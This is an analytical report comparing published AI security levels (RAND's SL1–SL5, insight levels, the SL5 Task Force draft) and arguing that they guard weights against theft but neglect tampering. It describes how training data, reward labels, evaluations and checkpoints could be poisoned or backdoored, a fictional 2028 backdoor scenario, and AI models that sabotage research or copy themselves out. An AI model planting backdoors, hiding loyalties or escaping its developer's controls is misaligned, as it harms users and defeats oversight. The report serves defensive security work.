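# Integrity and Tampering Threats Neglected by AI Model Weight Security Levels

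## Model weights, security levels and the meaning of integrity

Security levels for AI grade the protection of a developer's model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND (2024), proposed five levels for frontier models, the most advanced of their time. They run from SL1, which should keep out amateurs, to SL5, which might withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. The levels rate how well a developer can prevent someone from copying the weights, but some attackers want to change the model instead, perhaps by planting a hidden behaviour in it or sabotaging the process that produces it. Critics object that a developer could earn a high grade and remain exposed to these attackers.

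### From web text to a running model

Developers of large language models scrape training text from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, then filter out spam, duplicates and anything that looks malicious. They don't control public web pages and code repositories, so anyone can post text there and hope that the next scrape collects it. The filters run inside the developer's network, but attackers can target them too. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe how an intruder might replace a good filter with a worse one, or corrupt the data used to train the filter, so that poisoned text gets through later.

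The next stage is pretraining, in which a program feeds the model passages of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the program adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. At intervals it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights from which the run can resume after a fault. Banerjee and Aarne list what an auditor might want on record for a single step: the weights before and after, the calculated adjustments, the settings that control their size, the prediction error, the random seeds and the batch of data. Someone with access to the training system could interfere with any of these, or with the training code itself.

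A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers correct this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples that each pair a request with a good answer. Most of these examples come from private sources, so an attacker usually needs access to the developer's systems to alter them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this material less carefully than web text because they do not expect attackers to have tampered with it. They also note that outsiders don't need such access when a company trains on its users' ratings, since they can coax a model into bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

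Reinforcement learning follows this stage or runs alongside it. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers they would prefer. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a task has a checkable result, a program can do the scoring instead, as when a test suite checks code. Whoever controls the scores has a good deal of control over the model. If a reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers favouring one company's products, the main model would drift towards recommending them, even though nobody had written a training example that did so.

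Developers evaluate a model before release, usually at several checkpoints. Some tests measure ability and others look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and the results influence whether the model is released and with what restrictions. An attacker who edits the test questions, the grading script or the recorded scores changes what the developer believes about the model without changing its weights. A false pass can lead the developer to release a model that they would have held back after an accurate test.

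Finally, the developer copies the weights onto servers that answer requests. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's own internal use, public access through a programming interface, and installation on a customer's premises. A model that was sound when evaluation ended can still be compromised in any of the last three. Someone might replace its weights with a poisoned set or edit its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. Banerjee and Aarne note that an edited system prompt could contain the password that triggers a hidden behaviour planted much earlier.

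Developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote, so a compromised model can pass its faults to later models through that text. An attack may therefore continue to have effects after the compromised model is retired.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality, one of the three traditional aims of information security, means keeping information from people who have no right to it. In AI, the obvious breach is the theft of model weights, which lets the thief run a model without paying to train it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent for generating a thousand tokens from a finished model.

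*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, an American federal standard, defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". An attacker can breach a frontier model's integrity by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Availability means that a system works when people need it. An attacker can breach it, for example, by flooding a data centre with junk traffic until it stops responding.

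An attack on confidentiality, integrity or availability can leave the other two intact. Copying a model's weights doesn't alter the original, for example, and an attacker who plants text in a public code repository may change a model without reading its weights. Banerjee and Aarne think the three aims have received very unequal attention. Outages cost revenue, so companies protect availability without prompting. Confidentiality has RAND's framework, though developers have only partly implemented it. Banerjee and Aarne write that integrity has no equivalent framework to map the threats, define levels or give concrete guidance on defence.

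Integrity is harder to apply to a model than to ordinary software. Programmers write software as explicit instructions, so a reviewer can see an illicit change in the text. A model's behaviour comes from training, and the effect of a poisoned example is spread across the weights, so a reviewer can't find it in any particular line. Integrity can therefore mean two things. A weight file has integrity if it is identical to the file the developer meant to keep. The model has integrity in the fuller sense only if nobody interfered with the making of that file either. Checking that the file is unchanged will not detect poisoning that happened before the developer saved and signed it.

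### Five levels and five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines each security level by the attackers it should stop. It sorts attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and infrastructure behind an operation, and matches SL1 to OC1, SL2 to OC2 and so on. The report covers only theft of the weights. To decide what each level should require, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, asked experts to rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5, and generally assigned the countermeasures to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. It then made adjustments based on the experts' comments. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also done everything that SL1 to SL3 require. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could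 plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The figures below come from RAND's 2024 definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full. Each row gives the upper end of its class.

| Level | Class of attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
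| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state institutions | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years | $1 billion |

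OC3 covers both criminal gangs and insiders, meaning people or AI agents with legitimate access to a developer's systems. An insider has far less money and skill than a gang but doesn't have to break in. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though it concedes that the specific measures only partly overlap. This grouping matters more for tampering than for theft because much of the pipeline after pretraining is open mainly to insiders.

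The five classes describe who is attacking and with what means, so they are not specific to theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five when they moved from weights to the research ideas behind AI progress, and changed only the list of attacks and the measures against them. This is some reason to think the classes could also serve for integrity, though that would be a bigger change, since research ideas, like weights, are something an attacker wants to obtain.

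### Sabotage and subversion

Tampering is any unauthorised or secret change to a model or to what goes into making it. This definition follows Banerjee and Aarne, who say an AI system has integrity when it is free of "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its behaviour. They classify attacks on integrity by what the attacker gains.

Sabotage makes a model worse, for example by making it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or slower and more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne consider it relatively easy to notice, because developers constantly measure performance and a damaged model scores badly. They also doubt that anyone would have put serious resources into sabotage at the capability levels of the time, but they expect the incentive to grow as AI becomes central to weapons development. They compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged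 Iran's nuclear programme.

In subversion, the attacker alters a model so that it keeps working but in some respect serves someone else. Banerjee and Aarne arrange subversion by sophistication, beginning with systematic bias. Their example is a model poisoned to favour the Chinese Communist Party across the board. Banerjee and Aarne think such a model could do real harm if officials and citizens relied on it every day, but they consider it the least worrying case because the slant appears in response to any relevant question, so an evaluator who asks enough of them can find it. The slant is harder to remove, since further training can suppress the overt signs while subtler ones persist, and developers struggle to trace it to particular documents among trillions of tokens.

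Backdoors are harder to find because they stay inactive during tests. The trigger may be an ordinary phrase, a random string of characters or a feature of the situation. For example, a model might insert subtle security flaws when it detects signs that it is working on American government software. Banerjee and Aarne also imagine an autonomous drone that performs normally until it detects a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to engage. A careful attacker can require two triggers at once, including one that would never occur in the developer's own tests.

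The most extreme case is a secret loyalty, in which a model has a concealed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or group. The model needs no trigger or further instruction. It looks for opportunities across many situations and adapts to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne rate this the most severe long-term threat. They judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to do it, but might soon acquire them.

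According to Banerjee and Aarne, the difference between a backdoor and a secret loyalty depends mainly on the model's ability, not the method of attack. The same poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude slant might give a much stronger one a goal that it schemes to further. If so, an attacker's skill is a poor guide to how bad the outcome will be, and a developer could face a worse form of subversion next year from an attack no more sophisticated than this year's. This is a conjecture about future systems, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt whether poisoned web text, which an attacker cannot aim precisely, could instil anything as intricate as a loyalty.

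The distinction between sabotage and subversion is also not always clear. A coding model that writes poor code for everyone has been sabotaged. If it writes poor code only for a rival government's contractors, the damage is selective and benefits someone, so the model belongs with the backdoored ones. A useful test is whether the damage depends on whom the model is serving or what it is working on.

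Banerjee and Aarne leave out of scope a large group of attacks meant only to slow a developer's work, for example by introducing bugs or inefficiencies into the machines and software used for training. They nevertheless call such attacks quite plausible, especially in an arms race between the United States and China. These attacks need not affect a model's behaviour, because the model may never be finished. They are still tampering, and the word sabotage covers tampering that slows or wastes a model's training as well as tampering that degrades the model.

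### An honest bug and an open bias

Two cases show the limits of these definitions. In the first, an engineer rewrites the code that loads training data and accidentally makes it silently skip a tenth of the examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The finished model refuses less often than it should. Someone studying only the model could not tell this mistake from an attack. Yet it is not tampering, because the engineer had permission to change the code and hid nothing. The effect was not secret, since nobody knew about it.

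The older vocabulary is less clear about this case. "Improper" modification can include honest mistakes, and many defences guard against both mistakes and sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping redundant copies of training data to protect against accidental corruption and deliberate attack, and a good log of changes would expose the engineer's error as readily as a saboteur's. The distinction matters afterwards, when the developer must decide whether to correct a line of code or look for an intruder. A competent saboteur will try to make the damage look like a bug, so investigators cannot rely on the model's behaviour alone. They also need records of who changed what, and some idea of what that person knew. If the engineer finds the mistake a week later and conceals it, the incident can no longer be considered innocent.

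In the second case, a developer announces that its model will present one government's official positions as fact, publishes the policy and trains the model accordingly. The model may be a bad product, and a public agency may have good reason not to buy it, but nobody has tampered with it, because the people entitled to decide made the choice openly. It might still score the same on a test of political bias as a model poisoned by a foreign agency, since bias tests cannot show who made the choice or whether they made it openly. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that people disagree about what neutral would look like, so the tests measure distance from a contested standard.

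If the chief executive orders the same slant and conceals it from users and most of the staff, the order counts as tampering. It may be authorised, in the sense that nobody in the company outranks the chief executive, but it is secret, and the definition covers acts that are "secret or unauthorised". An employee who rewrites the system prompt without permission and openly announces it has also tampered, because the change was unauthorised. Having access to a system does not authorise every use of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the same view of theft, where an insider who hands over material that he may lawfully read still acts without authorisation.

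The word "secret" also needs clarifying, because developers keep most details of their training confidential for commercial reasons. If every undisclosed choice counted, routine development would be tampering. Banerjee and Aarne count only changes that could compromise a system's behaviour, but they do not specify from whom a change must be hidden. A workable reading is that it must be hidden from the people responsible for approving or checking the model, or from users who would object to being steered if they knew. Some cases will still be disputed. Banerjee and Aarne observe that news organisations and social media platforms already require staff to follow a particular line, and that the boundary between editorial standards and enforced loyalty was blurred before AI was involved.

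## What the published security levels protect against

Banerjee and Aarne make the critics' case at length, and Banerjee makes it more briefly in an essay of his own. Neither text sets it out in numbered steps, but the claims fit together as follows:

1. The published security levels grade how well a developer resists the theft of its model weights.
2. Measures that prevent theft do not suffice to prevent tampering.
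3. Tampering can do harm comparable to that of theft.
4. Therefore a developer can reach a high security level and remain exposed to harm on a similar scale.

The conclusion depends on all three claims above. The levels' narrow aim would hardly matter if the measures that keep thieves out also kept saboteurs out, and developers could reasonably ignore tampering if it did little damage.

The critics argue that anti-theft measures fall short mainly because tamperers have other ways to reach a model. Someone who plants poisoned text on a public website never enters the developer's network, so the protections around the weights do not stop them. Both texts rely on a fictional scenario set in 2028 to show the scale of the harm. Chinese intelligence officers steal the login details of engineers at a leading American AI company, study how its data filters work, and fill public code repositories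 with material that will pass them. The company's next coding model adds subtle security flaws whenever it recognises an American codebase. Millions of engineers adopt it, and the company takes nine months to discover the backdoor. By then, nobody can tell sound code from poisoned code.

Banerjee has doubts about this scenario. A backdoor that responds to every American codebase would activate so often that someone would quite plausibly notice it in testing. One that responds only to an obscure phrase would be easier to hide but would affect only code containing that phrase. He finds simple backdoors much more frightening if very capable systems are close, since one person with the password might then be able to use such a system without its restrictions. His greatest long-term worry is secret loyalties. The claim of comparable harm therefore relies on expectations about future models.

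The claim that the levels grade only resistance to theft is easier to check, because it concerns documents that anyone can read.

### RAND's scope and its effect on the levels

RAND limited its 2024 study to "theft, copying, or mimicry" of the weights of frontier models. Mimicry means reproducing a model without accessing its files, for instance by training a second model on its answers to many questions. RAND acknowledged that a model's integrity and availability also matter but excluded them from the study. It did the same with the secrecy of source code, training data and model architecture, the design that determines how a model's weights fit together.

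It gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. One was the size of the risk. Reproducing a frontier model's weights requires everything that went into them, including computing power, data and accumulated improvements in method. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which he might be able to infer from the weights. Nobody can then monitor or restrict what he does.

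Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which explains why theft is worthwhile but is a poor guide to where an attacker would tamper. Avoiding that cost doesn't help someone who wants to subvert a model, because he wants the developer to pay for the training and release the finished model with his change inside it.

The other reason RAND gave was that weights are easier to protect than the alternatives. They take up terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Most people who work with them never need to read the whole file, so a developer can make staff use an interface that resists copying. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data are hard to protect because much of the material comes from outside, so developers have less exclusive control over it.

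A developer has good reason not to spend money on keeping data secret if it doesn't control the data, but it should be more concerned about tampering because outsiders can access the data too.

The restriction to theft also shaped the contents of each level. When RAND asked experts how feasible its 38 attacks were, it told them to count an attack as successful only if it directly helped the attacker steal the weights. An intruder who became able to edit the examples used to train a developer's reward model, but got no closer to the weights, would have failed by this rule. RAND left data poisoning off the list because thieves are unlikely to use it. It mostly chose countermeasures to match the listed attacks, so it had no listed attack to justify a countermeasure useful only against tampering.

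The security levels still include some integrity protections. At SL3, a developer frequently compares its systems with a "gold image", a trusted reference copy of their correct configuration, and adopts protocols such as multi-person approval for sensitive operations on the weights. At SL4, hardware protects the monitoring logs, and all software must meet the third level of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a framework for verifying where software came from and how it was built. Both levels also incorporate general US government security standards, which include integrity controls for ordinary computer systems.

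These measures would hinder many tamperers, but they mostly check machines and programs. In RAND's overview of the five levels, no measure compares a checkpoint with an earlier record of it or checks training data for poisoning. SL4 requires the developer to stage automated and manual attempts to smuggle out the weights, but the overview lists no exercise in which testers try to change them. SL4 also includes occasional "employee integrity testing", but this tests whether staff are honest.

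The critics are therefore right about RAND's levels, and RAND comes close to conceding the point in its statement of scope. A reader could still miss that the levels cover only theft, because RAND defines each level by its attackers and does not mention their aims. SL3, for example, is a system that can probably thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Taken alone, that definition would cover an engineer who poisons the training data as well as one who steals a copy of the weights. RAND states the limit to theft in a separate chapter, which someone who reads about SL3 in a company's policy may never see.

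### Five more levels for research ideas

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. An insight is harder to guard than a file because it may be spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief can pick it up from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The study lists 44 attack vectors (ways of obtaining an insight) in nine categories, and matches five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to the five classes of attacker.

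Its central measure is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight and sharing it only with those who need to know. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary company practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, controls on insiders, divided networks and checks on suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, a developer could need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare or require government support.

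The published security levels all rate how well information is kept secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the danger as unauthorised disclosure, which could erode a technological lead or make dangerous capabilities easier to acquire. RAND's 2024 report ended by calling for work on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI components other than weights, and two years later the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed the confidentiality part.

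Levels built for secrecy may also give some protection against tampering. An outsider who doesn't know how a developer filters its data will find it harder to write poisoned data that gets through, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the filters secret and dividing the work on them among separate teams. They also acknowledge that this division concentrates power among the few researchers who know the whole filtering process. This is a problem for a developer worried about insiders, because those researchers have the best opportunity to tamper and hardly anyone else knows enough to catch them.

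### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

One published standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), does name integrity as an aim. It is version 0.1 and comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to.

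Its stated objectives are confidentiality, integrity and availability, for more than just weights. The protected assets include AI research and software, model outputs (which a rival could use to distil a copy) and model inputs (which an attacker could use to poison or backdoor the model). Thiergart and colleagues also treat an AI model as an insider threat if it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They expect the defences against nation states to cover much of this threat, and version 0.1 has no measures specific to it.

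The strongest provisions against tampering concern data from outside the developer. Such data must enter a staging area physically separate from the developer's internal systems, where automated detectors check it for poisoned training material, jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into dropping its restrictions) and other hostile content. Data that passes may move to the internal systems, and the rest goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors are working. The rule covers evaluation data, code, prompts and configuration files as well as training text, with stricter thresholds for riskier material. The developer also records which detector version screened which data, so that it can rescan the data when a better detector becomes available.

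Other provisions control what runs on the machines that hold protected models. These machines sit in weight enclaves, isolated parts of an already isolated network, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, and anyone can use it to check that a file has not changed since it was signed. The specialised chips that train and run models verify the signatures before executing the code. They also verify their own start-up process and accept only firmware, the chip's built-in control software, that the manufacturer has signed. The chips can then prove cryptographically to a remote party what software they are running, a process called attestation. Encryption also reveals any change to data as it moves between chips.

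Thiergart and colleagues assign every position in a company to one of five staff sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. Critical operations on protected models require approval from two people, and any operation on the weights must include at least one person at SenL-5.

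Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the American security clearance form, and at SenL-4 and SenL-5 the developer also interviews them and their referees. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on later employment. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Thiergart and colleagues regard this as the best that private companies can feasibly do, and suspect that vetting good enough to stop hostile states may need government help.

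The staff grades depend more on a person's access to weights than on their power over a model's behaviour. Someone who selects fine-tuning examples, or writes the scripts that score safety evaluations, may never handle the weights. A developer could classify that work as security-critical and vet the person accordingly, but a developer that applied the criteria narrowly could leave them at a low grade.

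Banerjee and Aarne recommend integrity measures that are a useful standard for judging both documents. Several use a hash, a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file.

| What Banerjee and Aarne recommend | RAND's overview of SL1 to SL5 | Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter training data for poison | Outside the study | Staging area, automated screening, human review of quarantined data |
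| Record where data came from and every change to them | Logs of access and of sensitive interactions | A record of which detector version screened which data |
| Require several people to approve changes to datasets | Approval by several people for sensitive dealings with weights | Approval by two people, chiefly for operations on protected models and their keys |
| Plant known poison to test the filters | Not listed | Not listed; how to test detectors is an open question |
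| Sign checkpoints and compare running models with a reference hash | Comparison of system configurations with a reference copy | Signed code and firmware, with no such rule for checkpoints |
| Examine the finished model for hidden behaviour | Not listed | Not listed |

The missing rule for checkpoints matters because weights are data, and the signing rules in version 0.1 apply to code. A chip that runs only signed code could still load poisoned weights if the signed program that loads them cannot tell one set from another. Thiergart and colleagues do guard against substitution, since an attacker would first have to get into the enclave and around the two-person rule. But version 0.1 gives the developer no direct way to discover a switch afterwards or to prove which checkpoint is genuine.

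The rules for code are looser outside the enclaves, where the wider SL5 network allows experiments to run in confined environments without full human review, because Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many of them. Some experiments will presumably produce text for training later models. The staging area screens data from outside, and it is not clear whether that screening would catch poisoned text that a compromised model wrote inside the network. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to give high priority to the integrity of such synthetic data.

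Not every omission should be read as a considered judgement. Thiergart and colleagues call version 0.1 a partial overlay, meaning a set of additions to SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the American standards agency NIST. They included only measures that need years of preparation, such as constructing secure buildings or persuading chip makers to add security features before a design is final. The complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, a demanding security baseline of the American defence department, and on the frameworks beneath it, which could bring in general rules for verifying stored files. A developer can start signing checkpoints without constructing anything, so the absence of this measure from a list of urgent long-term projects is unsurprising.

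This excuse is less convincing for full provenance records, which log where data, code and checkpoints came from and who changed them. Banerjee and Aarne expect the step-by-step training records they recommend to create major storage bottlenecks. They also want training runs that an auditor can repeat exactly, which will take further research. A developer that wants either by 2028 would need to start early.

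A larger problem is that the screening may not work. Thiergart and colleagues describe robust detection of hostile content as an open research question and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, the attackers SL5 is supposed to withstand. They still require staging and investment in research, but acknowledge that the necessary breakthroughs may not come. A developer could therefore follow every rule on incoming data and still train on poisoned data.

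To prevent theft, Thiergart and colleagues require a physical limit on how much data can leave a weight enclave, set so low that copying a large model out would take impractically long. The limit works even when every detector fails. Version 0.1 has no equivalent safeguard against poisoned data, which does its damage if it gets past the detectors and the human reviewers.

Thiergart and colleagues also let a developer choose how far its buildings should guard against threats other than theft. The physical requirements draw on American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, but which rules apply depends on the threats the developer prioritises, so two developers could follow this draft and build quite different facilities. One set of rules would suit a developer concerned with stolen weights and cryptographic keys, and another would suit one that also fears sabotage, autonomous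 misbehaviour by AI systems or the theft of research ideas.

The critics are mostly right that integrity has no equivalent of RAND's framework. Thiergart and colleagues give concrete guidance on protecting integrity, but only for the top level, so a developer working towards SL2 or SL3 has no lower grade of integrity to aim for.

### Company commitments

By 2024 several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published policies that tie stricter safeguards to more capable or riskier models. RAND observed that these policies often defined their own levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but had not yet specified concrete security measures. It offered SL1 to SL5 as a rough blueprint for these measures. Companies that use the blueprint could also adopt its restriction to theft.

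According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, the two groups that RAND placed together in OC3, while others have made no public security commitments. A developer could keep a promise to secure its weights against insiders and still let one engineer edit the reward model's training data without a second person's approval, because the engineer would not be taking anything.

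### Whether a framework may limit its scope

Defenders of the levels can reply that RAND was entitled to limit the framework's scope. RAND stated the limits openly and gave reasons for them. It called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and asked for further work on integrity. It also had a practical reason to be specific, since general security frameworks let each organisation define its own requirements, and organisations end up with very different ideas of robust security. A framework confined to one asset and one kind of loss can name particular measures, which experts can dispute and improve.

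Including tampering in 2024 would have required another list of attacks and another round of expert scoring. Most of the experts RAND consulted already agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain. Estimates for poisoning and backdoors might have been little better than guesses, and adding them to the theft levels could have made the scheme less credible.

This is a good defence of RAND, but the critics can accept it and keep their conclusion, which is about what anyone can infer from a developer's grade. RAND itself warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from others. It had in mind different ways of reaching the weights, and noted that money spent on keeping out malicious code does not make up for weak doors or bribable staff. The warning applies equally to an attacker who does not want to copy the weights.

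The defence is weaker when people use a level's name without its original limits. Thiergart and colleagues took the term SL5 from RAND but define it as a security posture for AI systems, without mentioning weights or theft. A developer that claims SL5 might mean RAND's version, which concerns stolen weights, or the Task Force's broader one, and even a developer that follows the Task Force may have designed its buildings with only theft in mind. A government agency worried about backdoors would have to ask which version the developer means. SL3 and SL4 have no broader version, so those grades indicate protection against tampering only to the extent that measures against thieves also stop other intruders.

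## Why measures against copying do not stop unauthorised changes

A developer that reaches SL3 or SL4 has adopted dozens of security measures. Some would hinder a saboteur as much as a thief, while others only make the weights hard to steal. The table sorts the main measures in RAND's benchmark by whether they would hinder copying the weights, changing them (or the data, code and results around them), or both, though none fully prevents either.

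| Measure | First appears at | Hinders | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored weights | SL1 | Copying only | A thief without the key gets an unreadable file. The training program has the key and will encrypt poisoned weights like any others. |
| Limits on outgoing data | SL3 | Copying only | They slow down whatever leaves, but an attacker can change a model without taking anything out. |
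| Restricted interfaces to the weights | SL3 | Copying only | Staff can run and fine-tune the model without reading its weights, but fine-tuning changes the weights. |
| Comparison of software with a trusted copy | SL3 | Changes only | It exposes altered programs. A thief who uses unaltered ones leaves nothing to find. |
| Records of how software was built | SL4 | Changes only | They help to expose a substituted program, but do not limit who can read anything. |
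| Least privilege (each account gets only the access its user needs) | SL1 | Both | Fewer accounts can read or write. People whose work involves changing the model can still change it. |
| Two-person approval | SL3 | Both | A second person can refuse a copy or a malicious change, if the rule covers what the attacker wants to change. |
| Staff vetting | SL3 | Both | It may catch a spy or a disgruntled employee, whatever they are planning. |
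| Isolated networks | SL3 (as an option) | Both | A remote intruder cannot reach the weights to read or alter them. Poison can still arrive with the training data. |
| Confidential computing (running a program in a sealed-off part of a chip) | SL4 | Both | The rest of the machine can neither read the weights nor interfere with the program using them. The seal is no proof that the weights were sound when they arrived. |

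RAND included the two measures that hinder changes but not copying because attackers often reach the weights by tampering with software. For example, a thief might replace a monitoring program with one that ignores a large transfer. RAND says that comparison with a trusted copy could also protect the integrity of the whole system, but sets this aside as a separate goal.

Only some methods of encryption also reveal whether anyone has altered the file. RAND specifies how strong the encryption should be and how to store the keys, but not which kind to use, so a developer could comply with either.

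### Interfaces that block reading but allow changes

At SL3, authorised staff may work with the weights only in ways that make copying difficult. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests software with two functions. One runs inputs through the model and returns its final layer's outputs. The other takes gradients, which indicate how those outputs should change, and passes them backwards through the model. A researcher can train the model this way without seeing its weights. But training changes the weights, so the same researcher could use poisoned examples to plant a backdoor.

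RAND wants the security team to certify that such functions are difficult to abuse, and its examples of abuse concern extraction. An engineer could extract all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight, or by choosing the loss function, the formula that measures a model's errors during training. A review focused on extraction would not cover the examples the engineer intends to train on.

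For SL5, RAND goes further and proposes keeping the weights inside a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules are tamperproof devices that store a secret key and use it without revealing it. The new device could run and fine-tune the model but would have no function for outputting the weights. RAND knew of no working version in 2024, but expected the approach to be far more robust than its other suggestions. Anyone with permission to fine-tune the model could still plant a backdoor in it, and an honest investigator could not take the weights out to look for one.

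Another option at SL3 is an isolated computer in a room that nobody may enter or leave with a storage device. Engineers there can run any code on the weights and produce as much output as they like, because the output stays in the room. An engineer could therefore also alter the weights, though the developer's logs should record what he did.

### Terabytes out and a megabyte in

Limits on outgoing data work because the weights take up a terabyte or more, and hardly any legitimate work requires sending out that much data. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, a server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, so a thief would need about 285 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, because a thief could use a compressed version or only part of the model. Copying a tenth of a terabyte would still take about 28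 years.

At SL4, hardware limits total output across all connections, perhaps to 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, copying out the whole file would take 20 years, and copying a tenth of it would take two. SL5 allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in 20 months, but several people must review and approve everything that leaves.

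Poisoned text is tiny compared with model weights. In the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If each document contained about 1,150 tokens (roughly 860 words), they would total just over a megabyte, about a millionth of the size of a one-terabyte model. Documents ten times as long would total about 12 megabytes.

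A limit on outgoing data does not stop this text, because the text is incoming. The server in RAND's example has a separate input channel through which authorised users upload code and data, with no stated limit on volume. If the developer also limited that channel to 400 kilobytes an hour, the poisoned text would still get through in about three hours. The limit would also make training impossible. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes, which would take more than 2,800 years to upload at that rate.

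Some changes do not increase the volume of data. For example, an employee could swap the labels on pairs of answers so that the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer in each pair, and the dataset would stay the same size.

Monitoring at SL3 is mainly meant to detect theft or misuse of the model, through signs such as jumps in traffic volume, long connections and more output than a human could read. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it, though it notes that many experts consider such decoys ineffective. Someone uploading a poisoned dataset would have no reason to open the decoy, and the upload could look like any other.

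A developer can forbid almost all copying of a model's weights and examine every exception, but it cannot forbid changes because much of its staff works on changing the model. It has to tell good changes from bad ones, which is a harder problem.

### Defences that work against both

Defenders of the levels can fairly reply that measures against theft also prevent some tampering. Apart from those who poison public text, most tamperers need access to the developer's systems, and they get it in the same ways as thieves: by stealing passwords, exploiting software flaws, bribing staff or compromising a supplier. An attacker whom the developer keeps out altogether can neither copy nor alter the weights. RAND's evidence that its routes to the weights are practical includes an act of sabotage, the Stuxnet attack on the Iranian nuclear site at Natanz. RAND cites a press report that the attackers set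 up several front companies to get one mechanic into the site with malicious code on a USB stick. A developer that blocked this route would be safer from both theft and tampering.

Two-person approval also helps against both copying and tampering. At SL3, two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and RAND insists that nobody should be able to bypass this, for example with a command that forces a change through. Sensitive code includes anything that can access the weights, which should cover the training program, so an engineer could not add a malicious line to it without a colleague's approval. At SL4, changes to the weight interface code must also wait, for example for 24 hours. The delay would hinder an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers and hoped to propose and approve a change overnight. Confidential computing helps too, because RAND wants the sealed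 part of the chip to run only code that the developer has audited and signed in advance, which blocks programs written to alter the weights as well as those written to steal them.

The approval rule is limited to what RAND defines as sensitive interactions, which include direct access to the weights, code that can reach them, and code or settings that affect the system's security. The definition does not mention training examples, reward labels or evaluation questions. A developer could extend the rule to them without any new technology, although two reviewers would probably miss more in a change to millions of examples than in a change to a program.

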